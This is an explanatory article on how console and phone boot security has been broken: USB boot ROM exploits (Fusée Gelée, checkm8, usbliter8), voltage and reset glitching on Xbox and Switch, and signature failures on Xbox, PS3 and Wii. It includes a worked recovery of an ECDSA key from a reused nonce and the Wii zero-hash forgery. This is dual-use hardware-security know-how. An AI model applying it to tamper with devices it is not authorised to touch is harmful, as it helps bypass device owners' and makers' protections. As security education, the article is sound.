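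The Tegra boot ROM had none of the defences that operating systems use to make this trick harder, such as refusing to run instructions from memory meant for data. Temkin suggests that Nvidia left out one common safeguard to keep the code simple and save scarce memory. A short boot ROM contains fewer mistakes, but here its simplicity made the one mistake easier to exploit.

A Tegra chip normally blocks access to the keys in its fuses before it starts the next program, but the attacker's program ran before that point and could read them. The attacker's program could also leave the console's internal storage untouched, in which case Nintendo's software would find nothing unusual at the next normal start.

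The Switch was the best-known device affected, but other products used the same chip. SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018) lists Google's Pixel C tablet and Nvidia's Shield media box.

### checkm8

A researcher known as axi0mX published the checkm8 exploit on 27 September 2019. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* put the number of affected Apple devices in the hundreds of millions. The flaw was in seven successive generations of iPhone and iPad chips, presumably because Apple reused its USB code.

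Hatleback, Dormann and Manion, writing for the CERT Coordination Center, which publishes security warnings, classify the flaw as a use-after-free. The boot ROM keeps using a piece of memory after marking it as free. If an attacker can put their own data there in the meantime, the boot ROM handles that data as if it were its own.

Checkm8 took control of the boot ROM without changing the code in the silicon, and it did not by itself make a phone accept unsigned software. Elcomsoft describes how other programmers added that ability. They had the phone copy the part of the boot ROM that checks signatures into ordinary memory, and changed the copy so that it skipped the check. Then they edited the table that the processor uses to locate each part of a program, so that it ran the copy instead of the original.

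A phone in this state will load unsigned software from Apple's own restore program. According to MacRumors, jailbreakers also expected to be able to install old iOS versions without a saved approval from Apple. Apple's per-phone approvals cannot prevent this because the phone no longer runs the code that checks them.

### usbliter8

Apple's A12 chip, released in 2018, did not have the checkm8 flaw, but it had a different one that became public almost eight years later. On 18 June 2026 the European security firm Paradigm Shift published an exploit for the A12, the A13, and the S4 and S5 chips in Apple Watches. 9to5Mac's list of affected devices also includes several iPads, the HomePod mini speaker and the Studio Display monitor. The exploit might be extended to the 2018 and 2020 iPad Pros, which contain variants of the A12.

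*Introducing usbliter8* (2026), from the firm Paradigm Shift, attributes the basic fault to hardware, specifically a USB controller designed by Synopsys. The controller writes data from the cable straight into memory, without help from the main processor. It keeps the address for the next write in a register and, after each write, moves that address forward by the number of bytes written.

Every USB request begins with a setup packet, which the standard requires to be exactly 8 bytes long. The controller stores up to three of these in a row, taking up 24 bytes. When a fourth arrives, the controller subtracts 24 from the address to go back to the beginning. But it subtracts 24 however far the address has actually moved, and it also accepts packets that are too short, which it stores in units of 4 bytes. If each packet takes up *s* bytes, then a round of three packets followed by the rewind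 shifts the starting point by

3*s* − 24

bytes. For correct packets, *s* = 8 and the shift is zero. For the shortest ones, *s* = 4 and the shift is −12. The first three short packets land in the first 12 bytes of the buffer, the next three in the 12 bytes before the buffer, and the three after that in the 12 bytes before those. By sending more of them, an attacker can work backwards through memory and overwrite whatever is there.

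The A11 is unaffected because its USB software resets the address to the correct starting value after every packet, so the error never builds up. The A12 and A13 are vulnerable because their USB software does not do this. A unit called DART could still have protected them by restricting the USB controller to its own area of memory, but their boot ROMs leave it in a mode that lets every write through. From the A14 onward, the boot ROM appears to set DART up correctly, so the controller can no longer overwrite other data.

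The rest was straightforward on the A12 because the USB code's stack lies shortly before the controller's buffer in memory. The attackers could work backward from the buffer to the stack and replace a return address, much as Temkin had done on the Switch.

The A13 uses a technique called pointer authentication to detect when an attacker has overwritten a return address on the stack. When the processor saves a return address, it attaches a short code calculated with a secret internal key, and it checks that code before using the address. An attacker who overwrites the address cannot produce a matching code. Apple also uses pointer authentication to protect other software on its newer chips.

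Paradigm Shift got around the defence without forging any of these codes. As far as the firm could tell, the boot ROM protected only the return addresses on the stack. The backward writes could also reach other data, including the boot ROM's records about DART. When the phone left DFU mode, the clean-up code wrote certain values to memory locations given by those records. By falsifying the records, the firm could choose where those values were written, which it used to stop the boot ROM's integrity checks from restarting the phone. It also timed some of its writes so that the processor would restore data the attack had damaged.

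Attacking the A13 took several attempts and many more steps than attacking the A12, but it worked. Although the signed addresses blocked the easiest method, the attackers could write to enough other memory to find another.

The exploit also needs unusual equipment. An ordinary computer cannot send such badly formed packets because its USB controller will not produce them. Paradigm Shift used a small hobbyist circuit board built around a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. Elcomsoft notes that even this board's built-in USB controller sends only valid packets, so the exploit's software has to generate the signals on the wires itself. The need for this equipment will deter casual users but few others.

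Paradigm Shift released a proof of concept, not a finished jailbreak, according to iClarified's *Unpatchable BootROM Exploit 'usbliter8' Released for iPhone XS Through iPhone 11* (2026). It could start a custom program or switch on a debugging connection that requires special hardware. By 15 July, less than four weeks later, Elcomsoft had extended it on the A12 to read and change memory and to accept unsigned software in Apple's usual format. Elcomsoft published this work, hoping that other developers would adopt it instead of creating incompatible versions. These functions were not yet available on the A13 or the watch chips.

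### What the exploits cannot do

None of these exploits works over a network. Using one requires the device, a cable and a way to put the device into its rescue mode, all of which the owner already has. *New Unpatchable iPhone Exploit Allows Jailbreaking* (Schneier, 2019) relays an interview with axi0mX and a malware specialist, who concluded that checkm8 would let people install malware only under very limited circumstances.

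The effect also ends when the device restarts, because the exploits change only working memory. Paradigm Shift calls usbliter8 tethered, and fail0verflow uses the same word for the Switch exploit. Having to repeat the exploit after each restart is a nuisance for an owner who wants it, but the restart protects someone whose phone an attacker has handled. It does not recover data the attacker has already copied, so someone who has read a Switch's keys once can keep them.

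The third limit is that neither checkm8 nor usbliter8 breaks the Secure Enclave. Hatleback and colleagues note that an attacker using checkm8 still needs the owner's passcode or fingerprint to reach the data the Enclave protects.

Apple had strengthened this protection by the time of the A12. On that chip and later ones, the main boot ROM sets a hardware flag before it enters DFU mode. According to Apple's *Boot Progress Register (BPR)*, the flag cannot be cleared once set, so an exploit delivered through DFU mode cannot hide how the phone started. On the A12, according to Apple's *Protecting keys in alternate boot modes*, the Secure Enclave then locks a setting it needs to generate the keys for passcode-protected data and refuses all requests to change it. As Apple describes it, even someone who knows the passcode cannot get around this lock. A thief therefore cannot read the photos on a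 stolen phone with the exploit alone, and an owner who uses it to start altered software may be unable to open their own photos.

Paradigm Shift warned that usbliter8 "opens up wider attack vectors" against the Secure Enclave, because an attacker who controls the main processor has more ways to probe the Enclave, but the firm did not demonstrate such an attack. In SecurityWeek's *New Exploit Bypasses Apple’s Boot Defenses, Affects Millions of iPhones*, Apple said that the exploit gives no direct access to files, photos or messages, and that it does not affect Macs or any iPhone, iPad or watch with an A14, S6 or newer chip. Apple also said it had fixed the vulnerability in newer devices years before the researchers' work.

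That is true of the A14, released in 2020, but it does not help owners of older phones. It is also unclear whether Apple knew about the fault in the USB controller. Setting up DART correctly guards against many mistakes, so Apple could have closed this hole without knowing it was there. Paradigm Shift advised people with affected devices to buy newer ones.

### Repairs in the factory

Makers can sometimes repair a boot ROM without redesigning the chip. Nvidia's Tegra processors have fuses that can hold small corrections, called ipatches, which the chip applies to the boot ROM's code. A manufacturer can add ipatches on the assembly line, but it then burns another fuse to mark the chip as ready for sale, which permanently blocks access to the fuses that ipatches need. Temkin therefore could offer no fix for devices that customers already owned.

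Nintendo seems to have used this method within three months. On 10 July 2018, SciresM, who works on Switch exploits, reported that some newly bought consoles were immune to Fusée Gelée, probably because of new ipatches, according to Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018). Some of those consoles were still vulnerable because they came with system version 4.1.0, for which SciresM had a separate, unpublished exploit, as Game Developer reported. The consoles Nintendo had already sold kept the flaw. One estimate, quoted in PC Perspective's *thou shalt not have unapproved fun on thy nintendo switch* (2018), put their number in the tens of millions.

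A maker could leave the patching mechanism open after sale. OpenTitan has a design for this, but its *Boot, ROM execution and Patching* treats it as a backup for very rare cases and advises chip makers to rely on it as little as possible. A patch changes the one program that nothing else checks, so anyone who could install a false patch would control the device from its first instruction. The code that decides whether a patch is genuine would also have to be in the boot ROM, and it could have flaws too.

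Cisco (2018) released an update that permanently disables activation of the recovery mode on its products that contain the Tegra X1. The faulty code is still in the chip, but an attacker can no longer reach it by the usual route. The update also prevents anyone from using recovery mode to rescue a broken unit. Equipment that a company's own technicians maintain can probably do without this mode more easily than a consumer product can.

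A new chip removes the known flaw but may introduce another. Temkin believed Nvidia's next processor, the Tegra X2, was immune to Fusée Gelée, and hoped the same was true of Nvidia's T214, which makers of Tegra X1 devices seemed likely to adopt. In *Making the Magic Leap past NVIDIA's secure bootchain*, Katze describes a different flaw that no update can repair, found in the USB recovery mode of every Tegra X2. Katze started looking in 2024 after the headset maker Magic Leap shut down the activation servers that its older headsets needed to work. The resulting exploit also runs on the computers in Tesla's Autopilot 2 and 2.5 driver-assistance systems, which use the same chip.

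## Breaking a correct check with timed power and reset faults

The USB exploits all depended on a mistake in the boot ROM or in the hardware around it. A device without such mistakes would still be vulnerable, because a processor can carry out correct instructions incorrectly. It works reliably only within certain limits of voltage, clock speed and signal timing. Someone who holds the device can push it outside those limits for less than a millionth of a second, at a moment they choose. Engineers call this fault injection, or glitching. Attackers used it mostly on smartcards until the Xbox 360, according to the forum user mike_hearn, who summarized Markus Gaasedelen's 2026 talk on breaking the Xbox One.

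The transistors in a chip need a minimum voltage to switch properly. Torus, a hobbyist who repeated part of Gaasedelen's work, explains in *Achieving Bliss Part 1* that if the supply dips for an instant, some transistors may produce a 0 instead of a 1, or the reverse, and the error carries over into later steps. A dip that is too long or too deep just makes the chip restart.

Suppose that a bootloader has loaded some software *m* and knows the approved hash *h*. Its check ends with something like this:

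if *H*(*m*) ≠ *h*, halt; otherwise, run *m*

A well-timed fault can make the comparison return a match when the values differ, or make the processor skip the instruction to halt. In both cases the unapproved software runs, even though the attacker has not learned the signing key or found a second file with the same hash. No feasible amount of computing would break the cryptography, but the processor uses its result to make a single yes-or-no decision, and the fault changes that decision.

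*Implementing Electrical Glitching Attacks* (Giller, 2015) lists security checks as useful targets, along with the code that checks the size of incoming data and the code that reads and writes memory.

### Timing, a pulse and many retries

An attacker needs some outward sign of how far the start-up has got, such as a status code, activity on the storage chip or a change in the processor's power draw. A small circuit detects the sign, waits a set time and sends the pulse. At first the attacker doesn't know how long to wait, so the circuit tries many delays.

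Most attempts fail, and the device either halts, as it should, or crashes. Neither outcome does much harm, so the circuit restarts the device and tries again automatically. A chip that crashes moments after power-on usually keeps no record of the attempt, so it can't lock itself after repeated failures the way a phone can after wrong passcode guesses.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

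1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attack that usually fails can therefore still be practical, provided that each attempt is quick.

### The Xbox 360

Microsoft designed the Xbox 360 to resist software attacks, and it mostly did. According to Free60's *The Xbox 360 reset glitch hack*, the discoverers' own account, every earlier hack had relied on one serious flaw in two versions of the system software. Microsoft then blocked that flaw, and the discoverers knew of none like it in the newer versions. In 2011 two hobbyists, GliGli and Tiros, got in through the hardware instead.

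A signal on the processor's reset line normally restarts it completely. GliGli and Tiros found that a very short pulse, sent while the processor was running slowly, changed how it executed code without restarting it. The pulse worked especially well on a routine that compares two pieces of data, causing it to return a match. The console's bootloader used this routine to compare the hash of the next bootloader with the expected value. GliGli and Tiros put an altered bootloader in the console's storage and sent the pulse during the comparison, and the console ran the altered bootloader.

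Two features of the console made this much easier. It emitted diagnostic codes during start-up, which showed when the comparison began. It also had a signal that slowed the processor, which gave the attacker far more time to hit the right instruction. On the original models, the slowdown was by a factor of 128, according to Positive Labs' *Xbox 360 security in details*, a later history by an engineer who worked on the attack.

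Each try had about a 25% chance of working, so an owner needed about four tries on average and had a 94% chance of success within ten. An ordinary Xbox 360 stops restarting after five failed starts, but the hackers changed the software on a small management chip so the console would keep restarting until the glitch worked. On the original models this usually took less than 30 seconds.

The redesigned "slim" model posed a further problem. The bootloader they wanted to alter was encrypted with a key unique to each console, which they did not have. However, the cipher worked by combining each bit of the program *p* with a bit from a secret stream *k*:

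*c* = *p* ⊕ *k*

Here ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Anyone who knows both the encrypted bits *c* and the original bits *p* can work out *k* = *c* ⊕ *p*, and then encrypt a different program *p*′ as *p*′ ⊕ *k*. GliGli and Tiros correctly guessed that the new bootloader began with the same code as an older one they could already read, which let them encrypt a tiny program that read out the console's key. This kind of encryption hides a program but does not stop anyone from changing it. Microsoft relied on the hash check to catch changes, and the pulse had defeated that check.

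Microsoft could have replaced the vulnerable bootloader, which was in rewritable storage, but owners of the slim model could always have put the old one back because it did not check the fuses that Microsoft used to revoke old versions. Microsoft had more success with the original models, where an update changed the start-up process and forced owners to use the less reliable method developed for the slim model. Positive Labs recalls that this was the only way to modify an Xbox 360 for almost six years, and that owners could wait several minutes for the console to start.

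Hobbyists later found a way to slow the slim model's processor by a factor of 640, after which the glitch worked almost immediately. The engineer at Positive Labs then set out to make the console's own management chip send the pulse, so that owners would not need to add a chip. The resulting method, RGH3, became the most widely used.

### Modchips for the Nintendo Switch

Few owners want to build a timing circuit and search for the right delay, so companies sold modchips, small circuit boards that do this work once soldered into a console. Several makers supplied them for the Xbox 360, including a group called Team Xecuter and cheaper Chinese competitors.

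The Switch gave this trade a larger market. Nintendo had fixed the USB flaw behind Fusée Gelée at the factory in 2018, leaving buyers of newer consoles without an equivalent exploit. In 2020 Team Xecuter released the SX Core for the standard Switch and the SX Lite for the smaller Switch Lite. These boards briefly disturbed the processor's power supply while the boot ROM was checking the first bootloader, and repeated this until the console accepted an altered one. They worked on repaired consoles and on those with Nvidia's newer T214 chip because they did not depend on a coding mistake like the one Nintendo and Nvidia had removed.

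A fault affects only the start-up in which it occurs, so the attack is tethered. But a modchip stays inside the console and repeats the attack automatically, so the owner hardly notices. When first installed, the modchip also searches for the right timing and stores the timing that worked.

The remaining obstacle was the soldering, which is done on tiny contacts next to the processor and can ruin the console. Many owners paid a repair shop to do it. US prosecutors charged three people connected with Team Xecuter in 2020, but other manufacturers copied the boards. By 2023 hobbyists had released free software that did the same job on a Raspberry Pi microcontroller costing a few dollars.

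### The Xbox One

Microsoft learned from the Xbox 360 when it designed the Xbox One. According to The CyberSec Guru's *How the Xbox One Was Finally Hacked After 12 Years*, a detailed blog account of Gaasedelen's talk, the Xbox One gave attackers no reset line to use and no way to slow the processor, and Microsoft had blown fuses to switch off the diagnostic codes. The boot ROM also paused 37 times during start-up, for random lengths of time. About half of the roughly 300,000 instructions that the processor ran in this stage served only to make it hard to tell how far the program had got.

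The Xbox One's boot ROM contained only about 19 KB of code, and mike_hearn reports that it had no bugs. Microsoft never published the code, so someone had to photograph the chip under an electron microscope and read off the bits. The abstract for the RE//verse talk *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) describes a boot ROM built to survive several deliberate faults from a persistent attacker with physical access to the console.

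Gaasedelen began in early 2024 with no experience of glitching. The first, modest success was getting the processor to emit diagnostic codes that track its progress through start-up. Early in start-up, the processor reads the fuses that determine whether it emits these codes. A faint electrical change on one of the chip's contacts showed roughly when this was about to happen. Over hundreds of automatic restarts, Gaasedelen shorted the processor's power supply to ground for a fraction of a microsecond at about that moment. Eventually the processor got past the check and began emitting the codes.

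The next target was the routine the boot ROM uses to copy the start of the next bootloader from a storage chip. The owner can put any data on that chip, and the data passes through the processor's registers during the copy. When the routine ends, it is supposed to restore what the registers held before, including the address of the next instruction. A fault at that point left Gaasedelen's data in the registers, so the processor jumped to an address Gaasedelen had chosen.

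This would have been enough on most consoles, but Microsoft had divided the boot ROM's memory into 12 regions and used the processor's memory protection unit to keep each step within its own region. An attacker who took over during the copy could reach only the memory set aside for reading storage.

Gaasedelen therefore added an earlier fault to the same start-up, while the processor was setting up the 12 regions one by one. This fault made the processor leave the loop too soon and skip the instruction that turns the protection on. After the later fault in the copy routine, Gaasedelen's program could use all of the memory, and it soon had full control of the security processor, before the chip derived its later decryption keys or enforced any signature. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* notes that the console required two different signatures on its software,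 but this did not stop an attacker who took control before the signatures were checked.

### How the odds multiply

Needing two faults in one start-up makes an attack much slower. Suppose that each fault succeeds once in 1,000 tries and that the two are independent. Both succeed together with probability

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

At one attempt per second, a million attempts take 11.6 days. An attack that needed only one fault, with the same odds per fault, would take less than 17 minutes. These times are averages, and an attacker who needs both faults has about a 5% chance of still having no success after 35 days.

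A real campaign differs from this, partly because the attacker has to find the right timing first. If each of the two faults has 500 plausible moments, there are 250,000 pairs to try. But an attacker who can tell separately whether each fault worked has only 500 + 500 = 1,000 moments to search. This is why the revived diagnostic codes were so useful to Gaasedelen, although they unlocked nothing.

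The second fault also depended on the first, because switching off memory protection changed the timing it needed. Gaasedelen ran millions of automatic restarts to find the new timing. The CyberSec Guru reports that these restarts wore out several of the console's storage chips, which Gaasedelen replaced with a sturdier industrial type.

After this tuning, each fault worked about 1% of the time, and both worked together about once in 10,000 attempts, according to Semiconductor Engineering. The CyberSec Guru reports that success took between one minute and half an hour. Making 10,000 attempts in half an hour means more than five per second, which seems possible because a failed attempt ends long before the console finishes starting. Further tuning should cut the wait to a few seconds, according to The CyberSec Guru.

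Finding the attack took about two years and a bench of measuring equipment. Gaasedelen also used AI to write software that imitated the boot ROM, to rehearse attacks without a console. Carrying out the finished attack takes only a cheap microcontroller, a transistor, a few wires and some careful soldering.

Other people have started to repeat the attack. Torus worked from the recording of the talk and revived the diagnostic codes with improvised parts, including two stacked transistors because one was too weak. The best moment for the pulse seemed to shift with the temperature. Torus had not yet attempted the two faults that take over the console, and a faulty timing circuit had delayed the work by a week or two. The talk spared others most of the research, but repeating the attack still takes some work. TechSpot mentions speculation that someone will turn it into a modchip.

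According to KitGuru, Gaasedelen said the attack works only on the original 2013 Xbox One. The later Xbox One S, Xbox One X and Xbox Series consoles are unaffected.

### What the defences cost an attacker

Random delays make the attacker miss more often. If a fault works only within a 0.1-microsecond window, and random delays spread that window over 100 microseconds, a pulse at a fixed time hits it once in 1,000 tries on average. Delays need no extra hardware, and the owner does not notice them. But they help only if they come between the last sign the attacker can detect and the target. Gaasedelen found a sign that the Xbox's designers had not hidden, tiny voltage dips that occurred when the chip read certain fuses. The chip set up memory protection at almost the same interval after those dips every time.

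Repeating a check forces the attacker to produce more faults. If each fault succeeds 1% of the time, a second check raises the average from 100 attempts to 10,000, and a third raises it to a million. Random delays should separate the checks, or an attacker who has found the timing of one will know the timing of the others. The Xbox One also kept a running hash of the steps it had completed and examined it at 13 checkpoints. If the processor had skipped a step or done one out of order, the console reset itself. This works against an attacker who wants to skip a check and let the boot ROM continue. It is less useful against one who redirects the processor to a different program, because the processor may then never reach the next checkpoint.

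Dividing memory into regions limits what an attacker gains from a fault, though it does not prevent faults. On the Xbox One, this defence probably made the most extra work for Gaasedelen, because an attack that had worked with one fault now needed a second fault and millions more restarts.

Voltage monitors are circuits that reset the chip when they detect a sudden dip in the power supply. To get past one, an attacker has to make a dip that is too small or too brief to detect but large enough to cause an error. Microsoft built monitors into the Xbox One but did not use them on the first consoles. One viewer of the talk, commenting in the forum thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, said they were not fully debugged in time. There is good reason to be cautious, because a monitor that reacts to harmless fluctuations would make customers' consoles restart at random.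 Microsoft had switched the monitors on by the end of 2014, according to The CyberSec Guru.

Attackers may still be able to get past monitors, because the processor has to act on their warnings. Gaasedelen suspected that a further fault could make the processor ignore them. If each fault works 1% of the time, the attack would again take about a million attempts instead of 10,000, not counting the work of finding the right timing. Later Xbox models also have a separate processor core to control resets, and Gaasedelen had no plans to attack those models.

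A more expensive defence is to have two processors run the same instructions in step and halt if their results differ. Retr0id, replying to mike_hearn's summary, said Nintendo does this in two parts of the Switch 2. Another participant suggested running the second processor a few steps behind the first, so that a single pulse would hit a different instruction in each. The attacker would then have to cause the same error twice, a few billionths of a second apart.

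## Leaked secrets and faulty signature checks

Owners have to glitch each console separately, but cryptographic mistakes take less work to exploit because one person can publish a key or forgery method that works on every console of the same model. Microsoft left a secret key in the original Xbox where an owner could read it. Sony signed PlayStation 3 software so carelessly that outsiders could calculate its signing key. Nintendo kept its signing key secret, but the Wii accepted forged signatures.

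### The original Xbox's secret key

Microsoft built the Xbox, released in late 2001, mostly from ordinary PC parts. The boot ROM was only 512 bytes. It held a decryption key, the same in every console, and used that key to decrypt a bootloader stored in a separate memory chip that an owner could replace or rewrite.

The Xbox's boot ROM was in a chip next to the processor, so the code and the key crossed the circuit board unencrypted each time the console started. Steil (2005), in *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System*, explains that putting the ROM inside the processor would have required a custom processor, which would have cost Microsoft much more. Steil belonged to a group that wanted to run Linux on the Xbox. A former Microsoft employee confirmed to the group that the designers thought nobody could eavesdrop on such a fast connection between the chips.

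Andrew Huang, then a doctoral student at MIT, did so within months. He first read the memory chip and found what looked like the start-up code, but its decryption routine produced only noise (Huang 2002, *Keeping Secrets in Hardware*). The console still started after he erased that code, so the real code had to be somewhere else. Huang thought the false code was a decoy, but according to Steil, it was an old draft that Microsoft's tools had included by accident.

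Huang considered opening the chip and reading it under an electron microscope, but that was too expensive. Tapping the memory would have meant attaching probes to at least 128 contacts. The connection between the two chips had only ten signals, and Huang spent about $50 and three weeks of spare time building a circuit board to record them. A commercial instrument for the same job cost more than $25,000. Huang then tried each run of 16 bytes in the recording as the key until one decrypted the bootloader properly.

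Unlike most decryption keys, this one also let its holder replace the bootloader. The boot ROM decrypted the bootloader and checked for a fixed value in its last four bytes instead of a signature. Anyone with the key could write a new bootloader, put that value at the end and encrypt the result.

The four-byte test could not detect changes elsewhere in the file. RC4, like the cipher that later exposed the slim Xbox 360, treats each byte separately, so those changes left the last four bytes intact. Microsoft had apparently assumed that one altered byte would garble everything after it.

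Huang recommended a public-key signature instead, which would have stopped an eavesdropper from making a bootloader the console would accept. But the code to check one would probably not fit in 512 bytes, and a larger boot ROM cost more.

### A hurried repair

Microsoft threw away thousands of finished chips and made new ones with a different key and an added hash check. The Linux group read out the new secret code two weeks after the revised consoles appeared. It did this with a compatibility feature left over from 1980s PCs that made the processor start from a different address, in memory that the owner could rewrite.

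The new hash, which Microsoft had built from a small cipher called TEA, was also weak. Flipping two particular bits in the same 32-bit piece of the bootloader left the hash unchanged, so the group could redirect the bootloader to its own program without failing the check. Steil notes that a standard cryptography textbook contained a warning against using TEA this way.

The repair also left an older mistake in place. If the check failed, the boot ROM was supposed to halt the console by running past the last address in memory. On an AMD processor this causes an error that stops the machine. Microsoft had planned to use AMD processors but switched to Intel, whose processors continue from address zero. A hacker known as visor put an instruction at address zero and made the check fail on purpose, and the console then ran visor's code. Microsoft did not pay to replace the chips a second time.

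Most of the 17 mistakes on Steil's list are of this ordinary kind, such as not reading data sheets, saving money in the wrong places and not testing the finished product. Steil also advises makers not to bother with measures that only make an attack harder, because someone will always overcome them. The Xbox One is evidence against that advice. Its random delays and separate memory regions only slowed attackers down, but the console went unbroken for more than twelve years.

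The original Xbox's kernel checked each game's signature with RSA, a widely used method, and this part of the console's cryptography did hold up. Steil's group found no mistake in the code, and some people tried to guess the 2,048-bit signing key but failed.

### How Sony gave away its signing key

Sony's PlayStation 3, released in 2006, used public-key signatures, so the console did not contain the signing key. In a talk on 29 December 2010, the group fail0verflow showed that outsiders could calculate the key anyway. The slides for the talk, *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010), describe the method.

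The group first needed the decryption keys for Sony's software. It got them through a flaw in a program that loads the kernel. The program copied Sony's list of withdrawn software into protected memory, relying on the length stated in the list itself. The attackers got in by using an overlong list, which overwrote the program's own code.

These keys let the group read Sony's software but not sign anything. The signing key came from a mistake in how Sony used a signature method called ECDSA. To sign a file with the hash *z*, the signer picks a secret random number *k*, calculates a number *r* from *k*, and then computes

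*s* = (*z* + *r*·*d*) / *k* modulo *n*

where *d* is the signing key and *n* is a fixed public number. "Modulo *n*" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. Dividing by *k* here means multiplying by whichever number gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by *k*. The finished signature is the pair (*r*, *s*), and anyone who has the file can work out *z*.

One signature therefore gives an outsider one equation with two unknowns, *k* and *d*, which is not enough to find either. If the signer picks a new *k* every time, each further signature adds another equation but also another unknown. Sony used the same *k* repeatedly. Two signatures then give two equations with the same two unknowns:

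*s*₁ = (*z*₁ + *r*·*d*) / *k*

*s*₂ = (*z*₂ + *r*·*d*) / *k*

Subtracting the second from the first removes *d*:

*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / *k*

and so

*k* = (*z*₁ − *z*₂) / (*s*₁ − *s*₂)

*d* = (*s*₁·*k* − *z*₁) / *r*

with all the arithmetic modulo *n*.

A real *n* has dozens of digits, but the method is the same with small numbers. Suppose *n* = 23 and *r* = 9, and one signature has *z*₁ = 10 and *s*₁ = 10, while another has *z*₂ = 3 and *s*₂ = 4. Then *k* = (10 − 3)/(10 − 4) = 7/6. Dividing by 6 is the same as multiplying by 4 here, because 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. Since 7 × 4 = 28, which leaves a remainder of 5, *k* = 5.

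The signing key is then *d* = (10 × 5 − 10)/9 = 40/9. Dividing by 9 is the same as multiplying by 18, because 9 × 18 = 162 also leaves a remainder of 1. The product 40 × 18 = 720 leaves a remainder of 7, so *d* = 7.

An attacker who knows *d* can sign anything. To sign a program whose hash is 12, the attacker computes *s* = (12 + 9 × 7)/5 = 15, and the device accepts the pair (9, 15) as the maker's signature.

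The mistake was easy to spot once the group could read the signatures. Because *r* depends only on *k*, the same *r* in two signatures means the signer reused *k*. According to a comment quoted in a newsgroup discussion with Grieu (2011), each of Sony's signing keys seemed to have its own constant *k*. Two signatures made with the same key were therefore enough to reveal that key.

The number *k* must also stay secret. The security firm Trail of Bits' *ECDSA* (2020) points out that anyone who learns the *k* used for a single signature can calculate the signing key.

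Other companies have made the same mistake since. *Randomness of random in Cisco ASA*, by France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the cryptography company CryptoExperts, examines about 313,000 certificates generated by Cisco security equipment. It reports about 82,000 repeated random numbers and lists the PlayStation 3 as a precedent.

### Why Sony could not take the key back

Within days of the talk, George Hotz published the PlayStation 3's root key. Anyone could use it to sign code that appeared to come from Sony, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011). A console cannot distinguish such a signature from Sony's own, because both are made by the same calculation with the same key.

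Sony could sign future software with a new key, but the consoles it had already sold would still trust the old one. Sony could replace the matching public key only in software it could update. According to bushing and colleagues, it could neither update nor revoke two loaders that run early in the PlayStation 3's start-up.

Rejecting everything signed with the old key would also have disabled the games that customers had already bought. A maker can avoid this by distributing a list of hashes of all its genuine old software and accepting nothing else signed with the old key. The list protects only devices that install it, and only if an attacker has not already taken control at an earlier stage.

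A leaked signing key would be just as harmful to Apple's system of separate approvals, because whoever held the key could approve old versions of iOS.

Signing keys can also leak without anyone having to calculate them. In March 2025, the security firm Binarly learned that a firmware package from the laptop maker Clevo contained private keys for Boot Guard, Intel's system for verified boot on PCs. The keys that Android phones use for remote attestation have leaked as well. Huang had suggested in 2002 that companies use equipment to manage signing keys so that no employee knows them.

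### How the Wii accepted forgeries

Two years before their work on the PlayStation 3, marcan and bushing (2008) described in *Console Hacking 2008* how they and their colleagues broke into Nintendo's Wii, released in 2006. They began by copying its memory. When the Wii switched to a mode for playing games from its predecessor, the GameCube, it did not erase most of its memory, and the group could reach the leftover data by interfering with contacts on the memory chip. The data included decryption keys and a readable copy of the system software.

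The keys did not let the group sign software, but the readable code revealed a flaw in the signature check. The Wii used RSA, in which the public key consists of two numbers, *e* and *n*. The console takes the signature *m* and computes

*c* = *m*ᵉ modulo *n*

If the signature is genuine, the last 20 bytes of *c* are the hash of the software. The console calculates the software's hash and compares it with those bytes.

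Nintendo's code made this comparison with a function meant for text. In the programming language C, a zero byte marks the end of text, so if both hashes have a zero byte at the same place and everything before it matches, the function stops there and reports them as equal. But a zero byte can appear anywhere in a hash, including at the beginning.

A forger could therefore supply a signature of all zeros. Zero raised to any power is zero, so the console would calculate an expected hash of all zeros. The forger then only needed software whose own hash began with a zero byte. Each change to an unused part of the file gave a new hash with a 1 in 256 chance of beginning that way, so a forgery took 256 tries on average. The tries take a few milliseconds in total, according to *Signing bug*, a page on the hobbyist reference site WiiBrew. Matching all 20 bytes would take about 2¹⁶⁰ tries, a number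 with 49 digits.

The forgery was this easy partly because the Wii also ignored the padding, the fixed bytes that a genuine RSA signature contains. marcan and bushing say this did not break the security by itself. But a padding check would have rejected a signature made of zeros.

Checking the padding would have slowed forgers down but not stopped them, because the text comparison would still have ignored everything after a zero byte. They would have needed a genuine Nintendo signature whose hash happened to contain an early zero byte. They could have attached it to their own software and altered the software until its hash matched through that byte. If the zero was the fourth byte, this would take about 4.3 billion tries on average, which WiiBrew estimates at under 30 minutes on an ordinary computer.

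Ordinary testing would probably have missed the flaw, because the Wii accepted genuine software and rejected almost all randomly altered software. *Final Event Style Sample Challenge*, an exercise from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, includes a nearly identical flaw and describes it as difficult to find.

Unlike Sony's leaked key, most of the faulty code could be fixed with software updates, but Nintendo released them slowly. Hackers first showed unsigned code running on the Wii in December 2007. Nintendo issued a fix in March 2008 that covered only one version of the system software, another in June that was easy to bypass, and a nearly complete one on 23 October.

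An early bootloader called boot1 had the same flaw. Nintendo could not repair it on existing consoles because the chip contained a hash of boot1, written at the factory, and would have rejected a corrected version. Nintendo also left boot1 unchanged in new consoles for a year. By late 2010, according to bushing and colleagues, 30 million of the 73 million Wiis had vulnerable bootloaders.

### The PlayStation 5 boot ROM keys

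On 31 December 2025, someone published keys from the PlayStation 5's boot ROM, according to The CyberSec Guru's *PS5 ROM Keys Leaked* (2026), a blog post that much of the press coverage relied on. Reports disagreed about how serious this was. HotHardware's *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* said that the console had essentially been cracked. The technology site Wccftech described more than 60 million consoles as effectively "unlocked" for life. Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* said only that hackers could now try to decrypt and study the bootloader.

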